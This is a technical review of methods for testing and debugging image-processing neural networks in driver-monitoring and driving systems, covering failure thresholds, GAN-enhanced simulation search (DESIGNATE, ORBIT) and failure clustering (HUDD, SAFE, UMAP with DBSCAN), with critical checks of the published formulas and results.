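The steering threshold is ambiguous. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* gives it as a squared error above 0.18 radian and equates this with 10.3 degrees. An error of 0.18 radian is 10.3 degrees, but a *squared* error of 0.18 corresponds to √0.18 = 0.42 radian, or 24.3 degrees. The conversion suggests the researchers meant the plain error. Anyone repeating the work should check the code.

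If the steering errors followed a bell curve and 7,169 of them exceeded 10.3 degrees, only about 40 would exceed 24.3 degrees. With a threshold of 24.3 degrees, an error of 20 degrees counts as correct, and a rare condition may produce too few failing images to form a cluster. A tighter threshold fills the list of failures with small errors that would make no difference in the car. Engineers then spend time on these errors, and serious failures can end up in clusters of mostly harmless ones.

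An average can also hide a large error. If 26 landmarks are one pixel off and the last is 80 pixels off, the average is 3.9 pixels and the image passes. If that last landmark is the corner of an eye, the software may crop the wrong part of the face. A second limit, on the error of the worst landmark, would catch this.

Classifiers also have thresholds, which are the lines between their classes. The clustering study counts gaze failures within about 11 degrees of each of the eight sector lines. These bands cover half the circle but contain 4,766 of the 5,371 failures, or 89%. Only two of the lines separate a bottom direction from a middle one, and 1,411 failures lie near those two. Most of the other 3,355 would not affect the distraction warning, so a supplier who applied the requirement from the first table would have a much shorter list to examine. The full list is still worth keeping in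 case another function uses the same networks.

### Where the images come from

Images from real drives show the conditions the camera will operate in. Fahmy and colleagues point out that networks trained on rendered images tend to fail on real ones, so real images yield failures quickly. But people have to label them by hand, and rare conditions seldom appear in them. A simulator avoids both problems if it has a setting for the condition. IEE's face simulator, for example, does not record the shape of a mouth or nose, so the researchers could not tell in advance which faces would cause errors in the landmark network.

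Choosing simulator settings at random mostly produces images that are easy for the network. A search algorithm can instead use the network's results to choose the next settings, as Fahmy and colleagues did in their 2022 work on hazard-triggering events. But the search can find flaws in the simulator as readily as flaws in the network, since a crudely drawn scene can cause a failure that would never happen on the road.

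### DESIGNATE: making simulated scenes look real

*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) proposes a method called DESIGNATE to deal with this. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two DNNs trained against each other. One generates images and the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs, so the first learns to generate more realistic images.

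They tested DeepLabV3, a DNN that assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road, building or car. DESIGNATE repeats these steps:

1. The search chooses a position and direction for the car. AirSim, a driving simulator, renders the view together with a map that gives the correct class of each pixel. This map is the *ground truth*.
2. A GAN called Pix2PixHD turns the map into a realistic picture. It learnt to do this from Cityscapes, a set of photographs from 50 European cities with matching maps.
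3. DeepLabV3 processes the picture, and the program compares the result with the map.
4. The program measures how much the picture differs from those already in an archive, using features from another DNN.
5. A genetic algorithm favours scenes with poor results and high novelty, then combines and varies their settings to produce the next scenes.

The result in step 3 is the overlap between the car pixels in the answer and those in the map:

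overlap = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of car pixels that the network labeled correctly, FP is the number of other pixels that it labeled as car, and FN is the number of car pixels that it missed. A perfect prediction scores 1.

DESIGNATE discards scenes without cars, scenes in which cars fill 40% or more of the picture, and positions off the road. It also discards a picture if DeepLabV3 scores more than 0.1 higher on the raw simulator image than on the GAN's realistic version. DeepLabV3 was trained on photographs and should do better on the realistic version, so a much lower score there suggests that the GAN has left out a car.

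The median overlap was 0.77 on DESIGNATE's pictures and 0.85 on pictures from random settings. On a quarter of DESIGNATE's pictures, the network identified no car pixels correctly, so the overlap was zero. Some of these zeros may not be real failures. The GAN tends to leave out distant cars, and if DeepLabV3 also misses the tiny car in the simulator image, both scores are zero and the filter keeps the picture.

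The retraining results are better evidence because they were measured on real photographs. Retraining with DESIGNATE's pictures raised the median overlap on 500 Cityscapes images from 0.82 to 0.90. The same amount of extra training without new pictures raised it only to 0.84.

Attaoui and colleagues also tested a network that recognises terrain in images from Mars, with a much cruder simulator. The network did worse on the images found by searching without the GAN, where the median overlap was 0.32, against 0.49 with it. But these failures mostly reflected weaknesses of the simulator, and retraining on the raw images lowered the network's average on real Mars images from 0.49 to 0.47.

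### ORBIT: searching without the right answers

DESIGNATE needs a simulator that supplies ground truth, and many don't. For example, PANGU, which the European Space Agency uses, cannot label terrain. In *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, Attaoui and Pastore (2025) introduced ORBIT, a method that drops the comparison with the map and instead uses four scores that don't require ground truth.

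- *Flipping:* the network processes the picture and its mirror image. The program mirrors the first answer and measures its overlap with the second.
- *Noise:* the program adds random noise to the picture and measures how much the answer changes.
- *Surprise adequacy:* the program compares the neurons' activations with those for the closest training image.
- *Dropout:* the program runs the network five times with different neurons switched off and measures how much the answers vary.

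For flipping and noise, the researchers first retrained the network for 20 epochs on a set in which half the images were altered in the same way, because the alteration itself could otherwise have caused the failures. The search therefore uses a retrained copy of the network under test.

ORBIT also replaces Pix2PixHD with CycleGAN, which learns from simulator images and real photographs without needing matched pairs. The main comparison still used Pix2PixHD, however, so that all the methods made their pictures in the same way. It covered only the Mars network:

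| Source of pictures | Median overlap on them | Real images after retraining: 5th percentile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | – | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| None (extra training only) | – | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Random settings | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| ORBIT, flipping | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| ORBIT, noise | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
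| ORBIT, surprise adequacy | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| ORBIT, dropout | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Flipping found the hardest pictures, and dropout did barely better than chance. The sign of the dropout score may explain its weak result. The search minimises its scores, but the printed formula uses the variation between answers directly, which would favour pictures on which the network is consistent. The formula for surprise adequacy may have the same problem, so it would be sensible to check the sign in the code before using either.

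Attaoui and Pastore stress that ORBIT improves the worst cases, which matter most for safety. The 5th percentile rose from 0.01 to about 0.20, but extra training alone raised it to 0.17. The upper quartile fell in every case, so the retrained networks did worse on the images that the original had handled best. With CycleGAN, the flipping version reached a median of 0.51, which suggests that ORBIT can work without ground truth with little loss in performance, at least for this network.

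Flipping a picture reveals an error only if the network's two answers disagree, so it misses cases where they agree but are both wrong. For example, the gaze network would get a perfect score if it returned "top centre" for both a picture with a hidden pupil and its mirror image. ORBIT's pictures also have no labels. For a safety analysis, engineers can cluster the pictures and inspect a few from each cluster, but for retraining they have to label the whole archive, about 650 to 870 pictures per run.

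### How a test set can mislead

In about 4,400 of the gaze network's test images, the head is within a degree of UnityEyes's limits of 160 and 220 degrees. Combinations of conditions are much rarer. UnityEyes draws gaze angles uniformly, so only three in eight of these images, about 1,660, also show an eye looking down. If the lid is nearly closed in one of every 20 of those, about 83 images combine all three conditions. The network could fail on all 83 and lose only 0.06 percentage points of accuracy. Engineers can detect such failures by generating a fixed number of images for each combination that matters and reporting the failure rate for each.

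Balancing a test set also distorts the overall accuracy. For the network that detects closed eyes, Fahmy and colleagues took all the closed eyes in their data and an equal number of open ones. Drivers keep their eyes open most of the time, so a carmaker cannot use the accuracy of 88.03% to estimate how often the network will be wrong on the road. That estimate requires separate failure rates for open and closed eyes, weighted by how often each occurs.

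Wrong labels account for a larger share of the recorded failures as a network improves. If 1% of the gaze network's test labels were wrong, about 1,330 images would be affected. The network would give the correct direction for most of them, and the test would count each of those correct answers as a failure. Nearly a quarter of the 5,371 failures would then be labelling mistakes. Consistent mistakes are harder to notice, because a network trained on the same wrong labels learns to give the same wrong answers, which the test counts as correct. Having two people label a sample independently can reveal many accidental mistakes, but if both follow the same wrong rule, only a review of the labelling rules will find the error.

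Generated images can also have wrong labels. Attaoui and colleagues compared DESIGNATE with TACTIC, a tool that changes the weather in real photographs. In TACTIC's rain and daytime snow images, the cars had disappeared but were still in the ground truth. The median overlap of about 0.10 on these images therefore does not measure how well DeepLabV3 performs in rain.

Even a correctly labelled image may show something no camera would record. Of the 506 failures of the closed-eye network, *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* classes 279 as unrealistic because the pupil lies well above or below the opening between the lids. But a real lid also covers the pupil as the eye closes, which a drowsiness detector has to recognise, so an engineer should compare these images with photographs of real drivers before deleting them.

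## Grouping failures by the neurons that drove them

Nobody can keep track of what 5,371 misread eye images have in common. Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs (HUDD), which Fahmy and colleagues published in 2021, automatically sorts such images into failure clusters and later uses the clusters to pick images for retraining. HUDD assumes that when two failures have the same cause, largely the same neurons produced the wrong answers. It therefore compares images by the neurons behind those answers rather than by their pixels.

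For each failing image and each layer, HUDD computes a *heatmap*, a table of numbers showing how relevant each neuron in the layer is to the network's answer. It then measures the distances between the heatmaps and merges the closest ones into groups.

### Tracing an answer back to single neurons

HUDD obtains the heatmaps by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced to show which pixels led a classifier to its decision. LRP starts from the score of the class that the network chose and distributes this score backwards, layer by layer. Neuron i receives a share of the relevance R of every neuron k in the layer above it:

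Rᵢ = Σₖ Rₖ × (zᵢₖ / Σₘ zₘₖ), with zᵢₖ = aᵢ × wᵢₖ⁺

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢₖ⁺ is the weight between i and k, or zero if that weight is negative. The sum over m covers all neurons in the same layer as i.

Suppose three neurons feed the score for "top centre". Their activations are 2, 1 and 1 and their weights are 3, 4 and −5, so they contribute 6, 4 and −5, and the score is 5. LRP divides this score among the neurons with positive contributions, in proportion to those contributions. The first neuron gets six tenths of the score, which is 3, and the second gets four tenths, which is 2. The third gets nothing, although it lowered the score from 10 to 5. The heatmap therefore shows only the neurons that raised the score of the wrong answer.

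The shares still add up to 5, a property known as conservation. But according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), some LRP rules can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) breaks the calculation between two layers into four steps. With positive weights only, they are:

1. For each neuron k in the upper layer, add up the products aᵢ × wᵢₖ⁺, plus a tiny constant so that the sum is never zero.
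2. Divide Rₖ by this sum.
3. For each neuron i in the lower layer, multiply these quotients by the weights wᵢₖ⁺ and add them up.
4. Multiply the result by aᵢ.

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) applies the same rule to convolution, pooling and fully connected layers, and passes relevance unchanged through the function that sets negative sums to zero.

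HUDD keeps the relevance of the neurons in every internal layer. In the gaze network, the eighth layer gives a heatmap of 43,264 numbers and the tenth gives one of 4,096. Fahmy and colleagues prefer internal layers to pixels because these layers can filter out irrelevant parts of the image, such as the background.

### From heatmaps to distances

Relevance values have different ranges in different layers, so HUDD rescales them. It finds the lowest and highest values in a layer across the heatmaps of all failing images, then converts each entry H to

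H′ = (H − min) / (max − min)

This *min-max normalisation* uses the same minimum and maximum for every image in the layer, so it divides all distances within the layer by the same number and leaves the clusters unchanged. It matters only when HUDD compares one layer with another.

The distance between images a and b is the Euclidean distance between their rescaled heatmaps. One subtracts the heatmaps entry by entry, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root:

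d(a, b) = √( Σ (H′ₐ − H′_b)² )

Take four images from a larger set and a layer with only two neurons. The rescaled heatmaps are A = (0.9, 0.1), B = (0.8, 0.2), C = (0.1, 0.9) and D = (0.2, 0.7). For A and B, the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14. All six distances are:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| B | | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| C | | | 0.22 |

### Merging the closest images

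HUDD groups the images by *hierarchical agglomerative clustering*. Each image starts as a cluster of its own, and the algorithm merges two clusters at a time until only one is left. HUDD uses *Ward linkage*, which always chooses the merger that adds least to the squared distances between images and the centre of their cluster. For clusters of n₁ and n₂ images whose centres lie a distance D apart, a merger adds

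n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × D²

Merging A and B adds ½ × 0.02 = 0.01, less than any other pair, so they merge first. C and D merge next, adding ½ × 0.05 = 0.025. Merging D into the cluster of A and B instead would have added 0.48. The last merger joins the two pairs and adds 0.91, about 36 times as much as the one before, which suggests stopping at two clusters.

HUDD uses the Python library SciPy for this step. SciPy's clustering function uses a different linkage by default, so the programmer has to specify Ward linkage. The function also takes the distances as a single list. If given a square table, it treats each row as an observation and clusters the wrong data. Murtagh and Legendre (2014) point out that the "ward" option of R's standard clustering function needs squared distances, which its documentation did not mention.

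### Choosing the number of clusters and the layer

The record of mergers contains every possible number of clusters, so HUDD needs a rule for choosing one. For each number K, it calculates the *weighted intra-cluster distance* (WICD). If ICDⱼ is the average distance between all pairs of images in cluster j, nⱼ is the number of images in that cluster and n is the number of all failing images, then

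WICD = (1/K) × Σⱼ ICDⱼ × nⱼ/n

For the two pairs above, this gives (0.14 × ½ + 0.22 × ½) / 2 = 0.09. With all four images in one cluster, it gives 0.70. A cluster of one image has no pairs, so a program has to set its ICD to zero to avoid dividing by zero.

WICD falls as K grows, steeply at first and then hardly at all. To find where it levels off, HUDD estimates the slope of the curve at each K from the neighbouring values:

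slope(K) ≈ [WICD(K−2) − 8 × WICD(K−1) + 8 × WICD(K+1) − WICD(K+2)] / 12

The *knee-point method* then fits a smooth curve to these slopes and picks the point on the curve furthest from a straight line between its two ends. The largest K the engineer tries fixes one end of that line, so it can change the result and belongs in the record of settings. Fahmy and colleagues use the kneed library for this calculation.

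HUDD repeats the procedure for every layer and keeps the clusters from the layer with the lowest WICD.

This last comparison has a flaw. The weights nⱼ/n add up to one, so the sum in the formula is already an average. Dividing it by K again lowers the WICD of any layer with many clusters, even if the images in them are less alike. Two invented layers show the effect:

| | Layer P | Layer Q |
|---|---|---|
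| Number of clusters | 10 | 20 |
| Weighted average distance within clusters | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| WICD | 0.20 | 0.15 |

HUDD would choose layer Q, although the images in its clusters lie 50% further apart.

The division also affects the choice of K within a layer. Even if the average distance within clusters never fell, WICD would halve between one cluster and two and drop to a tenth at ten, giving the curve a knee unrelated to the images. Fahmy and colleagues introduced the size weights because the curve of the plain average bent too gently to show a knee. Some of the sharper bend probably comes from the extra division. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* gives the same formula.

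Euclidean distance also grows with the number of entries in a layer. If every entry differs by 0.1 between two images, their distance is 0.1 × √43,264 = 20.8 in the gaze network's eighth layer but only 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4 in the tenth. Min-max normalisation doesn't correct for this. It also means that one extreme relevance value stretches the range and shrinks every other distance in the layer.

An engineer can avoid these effects by comparing all layers at the same number of clusters, leaving out the division by K, and dividing the weighted average by the average distance between all pairs of images in the layer. For the four images in two clusters, this ratio is 0.18 / 0.70 = 0.26. The published results give the number of clusters only for the layers that HUDD chose, so it is unclear how often a corrected formula would have changed the choice of layer.

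### What the gaze clusters showed

The 16 gaze clusters contain 336 images on average. Fahmy and colleagues describe five of them:

| Cluster | What the images share | Where the problem lies |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | A barely visible pupil, because the face is in an unlikely position | The simulator's controls |
| C2 | A barely visible pupil, because the eye is closed | No label for closed eyes |
| C3 | A gaze close to the border between top centre and top right | The training set |
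| C4 | A gaze close to a sector border | The training set |
| C5 | An eye that looks at the middle of the circle | No "middle centre" label |

Sorting the failures by the network's wrong answer would have produced different groups. C5 combines two wrong answers, top centre and top left, that have the same cause. C3 also contains eyes wrongly labelled top centre, but HUDD put these in a separate cluster because they were looking just across the border from top centre.

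C2 deserves more attention for the distraction warning than its name suggests. People's upper eyelids drop when they look down, so images of a driver reading a phone may resemble those in C2.

### How well the clusters matched plausible causes

The evaluation covered six networks. Besides IEE's four, which process gaze, closed eyes, head pose and facial landmarks, it included one that detects eyeglasses and one that recognises traffic signs, both trained on real photographs. Fahmy and colleagues assumed that an engineer looks at five images per cluster:

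| Network | Failures | Clusters | Share of failures to inspect | Clusters with a plausible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 5,371 | 16 | 1.49% | 86.66% |
| Closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 13.82% | 57.14% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 5.38% | 88.24% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.84% | not scored |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 8.35% | not scored |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.31% | not scored |

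The landmark network has so many clusters because HUDD ran seven times on it, once for each part of the face, such as the nose or the left eye. This network returns positions rather than class scores, so LRP started from the landmark with the largest error.

To score a cluster, the researchers used the simulator's record of how it had made each image. They listed in advance the parameters likely to cause failures and the *unsafe values* of each. For the gaze angle, these values are the eight sector borders. For the horizontal head angle, they are the simulator's two limits. A cluster counted as having a plausible cause if one of the listed parameters met two conditions:

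- It varied at least 50% less within the cluster than among all failures, where the reduction is 1 − (variance in the cluster / variance among all failures).
- Its average in the cluster was close to an unsafe value. For angles, this means within a quarter of the gap between neighbouring unsafe values.

The sector borders are 45 degrees apart. A cluster with an average gaze angle of 70 degrees passes the second condition because that angle is only 2.5 degrees from the border at 67.5 degrees.

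The gaze figure of 86.66% is 13 out of 15 clusters, but the same paper lists 16 clusters for this network. With the missing cluster included, the share would be 14 out of 16 (87.5%) if that cluster passed and 13 out of 16 (81.25%) if it did not.

The score leaves out some useful clusters, which failed the test even though people could see what their images shared. In one gaze cluster the eyes were abnormally wide open, but the relevant parameter varied only 44% less than among all failures. In two head-pose clusters the faces showed white teeth, which never appeared in the training images and stand out in grey-scale pictures. Several clusters from the closed-eye network contained narrow, almond-shaped eyes, which the simulator has no setting for.

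In another respect, the test is too easy. Putting each of the 5,371 gaze failures in its own cluster would give every cluster a variance of zero, and at least 89% of the clusters would pass, because that share of the failures lies within about 11 degrees of a sector border. This would beat HUDD's score without saving the engineer any work. HUDD's percentage is informative only because HUDD reached it with so few clusters.

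The variance results are more convincing. In every gaze and head-pose cluster, at least one parameter varied at least 50% less than it did among all failures. A typical gaze cluster has hundreds of images, so this is very unlikely to happen by chance. The same was true of 96% of landmark clusters, but this is weaker evidence because those clusters averaged only 22 images and the reduction could appear in any of 54 coordinates.

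Most clusters can be explainable even when the clusters together miss some causes of failure. Fahmy and colleagues claimed that HUDD had identified all the distinct causes. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, later counted the unsafe values that at least one HUDD cluster revealed. These made up 71% of the unsafe values for gaze, 50% for closed eyes and 60% for head pose. For gaze, the clusters revealed all eight sector borders but missed heads turned fully to the left and heads tilted to either extreme.

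This count also has weaknesses, because it relies on the assumption that the network fails at every unsafe value and because it includes hidden pupils among the values that HUDD missed, although C1 and C2 plainly show them. All these results come from a single run of HUDD per network, because Attaoui and colleagues found ten runs too slow. Five of the six networks follow AlexNet, a design from 2012, so the results are weak evidence about newer types of network.

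### What the method costs

HUDD computes the distance between every pair of failing images. For n failures, that makes n(n − 1)/2 distances, so doubling the failures roughly quadruples the distances. The gaze network has 14.4 million, and computing them for the eighth layer alone takes more than 600 billion subtractions. On a university computing cluster, the whole clustering step took from 40 minutes for the closed-eye network to 14 hours for the gaze network. Fahmy and colleagues suggest running it overnight, which is reasonable for an analysis that a project repeats only after each retraining. The published tool also saves each table of distances as an Excel file, whose sheets hold at most 16,384 columns, so a project with more failures than that has to change the code.

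Large heatmaps can also make the clusters less distinct. Often only a small share of a layer's neurons is relevant to a failure, and Attaoui and colleagues warn that many tiny differences among the rest can distort the distance. If 43,000 irrelevant entries differ by 0.01 each, they contribute 0.01 × √43,000 = 2.1 to the distance, slightly more than the 0.2 × √100 = 2.0 contributed by a hundred relevant entries that differ by 0.2 each. HUDD also has trouble with defects that affect the whole image.

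Access to the network is often the bigger obstacle. LRP needs the weights and activations of every layer, plus a suitable rule for each type of layer. Fahmy and colleagues supply versions of two designs with LRP built in, AlexNet for classification and KPNet for predicting numbers. Engineers who use another design have to add LRP themselves. IEE can do this because it trains its own networks. A carmaker that buys a network it cannot open or modify has no way to compute the heatmaps.

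## Grouping failures by how the images look, and choosing a method

A carmaker that buys a closed network can still run it and collect the images on which it fails. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this situation called SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction). SAFE takes only the failing images as input and, unlike HUDD, groups them by how they look.

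### Describing an image with another network

Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, because moving a face slightly to one side changes almost every pixel. SAFE instead describes each image with a second network, VGG-16, which is unrelated to the one under test. VGG-16 was trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs, to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. Its inner layers respond to edges, textures and shapes, which occur in other images too. Engineers call this reuse of a trained network *transfer learning*.

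SAFE groups the images in four steps:

1. Shrink each failing image to 224 × 224 pixels, the input size of VGG-16.
2. Run VGG-16 on it and keep 512 activations from a late layer. These numbers are the image's *features*.
3. Reduce the 512 features to 256 by principal component analysis (PCA).
4. Group the images with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions.

Two details in the paper can mislead anyone who repeats these steps. For step 1, the paper names NumPy's "reshape" function, which rearranges numbers but cannot shrink an image, so the programmer needs a resizing function from an image library. For step 2, the paper takes 512 features from a fully connected layer, but the inner fully connected layers of VGG-16 have 4,096 neurons. *SAFE* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024), which describes the published tool, gives 4,096 features. Readers can check the clustering notebook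 in the replication package, *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*.

### DBSCAN: core, border and noise points

DBSCAN has two parameters, a distance ε and a number MinPts. It treats each image as a point and sorts the points into three kinds:

- A *core point* has at least MinPts points within distance ε.
- A *border point* has fewer, but lies within ε of a core point.
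- A *noise point* is neither, and DBSCAN leaves it out of every cluster.

Core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster, together with their border points.

Suppose seven images have only one feature each, with the values 1.0, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 5.0, 5.2 and 9.0. Let ε be 0.4 and MinPts be 3. Each image counts as one of its own neighbours, as in the Python library scikit-learn. The image at 1.3 has three points within ε (1.0, 1.3 and 1.6), so it is a core point, as is the image at 1.6. The images at 1.0 and 1.9 have only two each and are border points. These four images form a cluster, although its ends are 0.9 apart, more than twice ε. Clusters can therefore grow into long or curved shapes, which centre-based methods tend to split.

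The other three images are noise. The one at 9.0 is unlike any other, but those at 5.0 and 5.2 are very alike and may well share a cause. With MinPts at 2, they would form a cluster. In a real example from Attaoui and colleagues, ten images of an eye in an unusual position form a cluster if MinPts is 10 or less. Otherwise they are noise, which SAFE does not show to the engineer.

### Setting ε and MinPts

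To choose ε, SAFE measures the distance from each image to its closest neighbour, sorts these distances in ascending order and takes the value at which the curve bends sharply upwards. It then runs DBSCAN with several values of MinPts and keeps the result with the highest *silhouette index*. For one image, this index is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the image's average distance to the other images in its cluster, and b is its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The formula in the paper has a misprint in the denominator. In the example with MinPts set to 2, the image at 1.3 has a = 0.4 and b = 3.8, so s = 0.89. A value near 1 means a tight, well-separated cluster.

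The treatment of noise affects this choice. Scikit-learn gives all noise points the same label, so its silhouette function counts them as one more cluster unless the programmer removes them. Removing them favours settings that discard the difficult images. An engineer should therefore record how many images were labelled as noise, along with ε and MinPts.

For the 1,580 failures of IEE's head-pose network, the procedure gave ε = 0.9, MinPts = 9 and 20 clusters.

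### SAFE against HUDD

Attaoui and colleagues ran SAFE on ten separately trained versions of three of IEE's networks and compared the medians with a single run of HUDD:

| Network | Clusters: SAFE / HUDD | Clusters with a plausible cause | Unsafe values revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 25 / 16 | 86% / 86% | 92% / 71% |
| Closed eyes | 26 / 14 | 100% / 57% | 64% / 50% |
| Head pose | 24 / 17 | 90% / 88% | 80% / 60% |

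SAFE revealed more unsafe values on all three networks, but it also produced more clusters, and each extra cluster is another chance to reveal an unsafe value. On real photographs, however, it put about 820 failures of the eyeglasses network into just two clusters, from which an engineer can learn very little.

The savings in time and storage are clearer. Extracting the features took at most three and a half minutes per network, while HUDD took 16 to 65 minutes just to generate its heatmaps. The features took up at most 74 megabytes, and the heatmaps up to 79 gigabytes.

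### Why UMAP separates clusters better than PCA

PCA finds the directions in which the images' features vary most and keeps each image's position along them. But these directions may not separate the causes of failure. In pictures of drivers, for example, the features may vary most with which way the head is turned. If blur changes the features less, PCA can discard much of the information that distinguishes blurred images from sharp ones.

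UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) tries to preserve neighbourhoods instead:

1. It finds the nearest neighbours of each image, using all the features.
2. It links the image to these neighbours, with weaker links to the more distant ones. The scale depends on how far away the neighbours are, so an image in a sparse region can still have strong links.
3. It places all the images on a plane and moves them until linked images lie close together and the others lie apart.

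UMAP places the images in compact clusters with gaps between them. Because the scale in step 2 is local, groups that were loose in the original features become about as tight as the rest, so a single ε works for all of them. However, the distances between clusters mean little, and UMAP can split one group into several. The layout also depends on random numbers, so the random seed should be recorded with the other settings.

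When Attaoui and colleagues designed SAFE, they compared the two methods by silhouette index. They found them about equal and chose PCA because it was faster. A later test with known causes of failure gave a very different result.

### Testing 99 pipelines on known causes

*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* compares 99 *pipelines*, each combining one of 11 sources of features with PCA, UMAP or no dimensionality reduction, and then with one of three clustering algorithms. Eight of the sources come from four ImageNet networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and Xception), each used with and without further training. The other three are HUDD's heatmaps, heatmaps of the input pixels, and an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and restore them.

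The other two algorithms were HDBSCAN, a variant of DBSCAN that adapts ε to each cluster, and K-means. K-means places K centres among the images, assigns each image to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the middle of its images. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The researchers tried values of K from 5 to 35 and chose one using the knee-point method.

To know the causes in advance, they took images that a network had interpreted correctly and altered them until it failed. They did this for six networks: gaze, closed eyes, head pose, rear-seat occupancy, steering angle and car positions. Nine alterations served as the *failure scenarios*:

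- For all six networks, they added noise, blurred the image, darkened it, or shrank it onto a black background.
- For the head-pose network, they also drew a hand, a mask, sunglasses or eyeglasses on the face.
- For the seat network, they also placed an everyday object, such as a washing machine, on the rear seat.

That makes 6 × 4 + 4 + 1 = 29 scenarios to find. The researchers mixed the altered images with some of each network's original failures before clustering them.

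They scored the results with two measures. The *purity* of a cluster C is the largest share of its images that belong to one scenario f:

purity(C) = max over f of (images of f in C) / (images in C)

*Coverage* is the share of scenarios for which at least one cluster is sufficiently pure:

coverage = (scenarios that make up at least 90% of some cluster) / (all scenarios)

A cluster of 12 dark images and one blurred image has a purity of 12/13 = 92%, so it covers darkness. It does not cover blur, which needs its own cluster. Adding a second blurred image lowers the purity to 12/14 = 86%, and the cluster then covers neither darkness nor blur.

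Small clusters make both measures easier to satisfy. The average purity gives a cluster of two images as much weight as one of 76, and images that DBSCAN discards as noise do not lower it. For the gaze network, darkness counts as covered if one cluster contains 12 of the 80 dark images, regardless of where the other 68 are.

### What the comparison found

These are averages over the six networks:

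| Features | Reduction | Clustering | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-50 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| Inception-V3 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 90.7% | 100% |
| Xception | UMAP | DBSCAN | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| VGG-16 | None | DBSCAN | 87.5% | 65.8% |
| VGG-16 | PCA | DBSCAN | 87.7% | 54.6% |
| VGG-16 | UMAP | K-means | 91.0% | 82.1% |
| VGG-16 with further training | UMAP | DBSCAN | 40.4% | 16.7% |
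| HUDD's heatmaps | UMAP | DBSCAN | 63.1% | 76.7% |
| Pixel heatmaps | UMAP | DBSCAN | 60.4% | 65.0% |

With the same features and clustering algorithm, UMAP covered 96.7% of the scenarios and PCA 54.6%. Part of this gap may come from the settings, because the researchers kept only 10 features after PCA, whereas SAFE keeps 256. They had chosen 10 by silhouette index on the head-pose network. The researchers also dropped HUDD's hierarchical clustering after a preliminary trial, so the figures compare components of SAFE and HUDD rather than the two published methods.

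*Fine-tuning*, the further training of an ImageNet network on images from the task at hand, made the grouping much worse. The researchers fine-tuned on each network's test set without the altered images, since engineers would not have examples of conditions they had not yet discovered. A VGG-16 fine-tuned to distinguish gaze directions produces features that describe gaze direction and loses some of its ability to represent other things, so the blurred images scatter among the eight directions.

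The heatmaps did worse mainly because the alterations, such as noise, blur and darkness, affect every pixel. Suppose two blurred faces each have a shadow, one across the mouth and the other across the eyes. The network may rely on different parts of the two faces, so their heatmaps differ and the images end up in different clusters. VGG-16 responds to the blur itself, because fine edges are missing throughout both images and the features that depend on them are weak.

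Of the 29 scenarios, 24 alter the whole image, and most of these alterations are obvious at a glance. This favours any method that groups images by appearance. Conditions that affect only a small part of the image, such as a half-hidden pupil, are a harder test, and the comparison includes few of them.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. In the detailed results for the gaze, closed-eye and head-pose networks, HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN have a purity of 59% to 70%. A summary in the same paper gives 99% for the same networks and altered images, without explaining the difference. If the summary is right, heatmaps were almost as good as VGG-16 on those networks.

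### Conditions with few images

According to the abstract, the results hold even for scenarios found in only a small percentage of the failing images. To test this, the researchers made ten new sets of images for each network and randomly varied the number of images per scenario. They called a scenario infrequent if its share of the set was below the median of 18%.

| Pipeline | Coverage, frequent scenarios | Coverage, infrequent scenarios |
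|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 100% | 85% |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 99% | 82% |
| Xception, UMAP, DBSCAN | 98% | 73% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 98% | 71% |
| VGG-16, no reduction, K-means | 86% | 51% |
| VGG-16, UMAP, K-means | 87% | 46% |

The claim is only partly true. With VGG-16, coverage stayed above 90% for scenarios that made up 5% to 20% of the images. No pipeline did well on scenarios below 5%, where the best one used Inception-V3. A share of 18% is also hardly rare, since five equally common scenarios would each have 20%.

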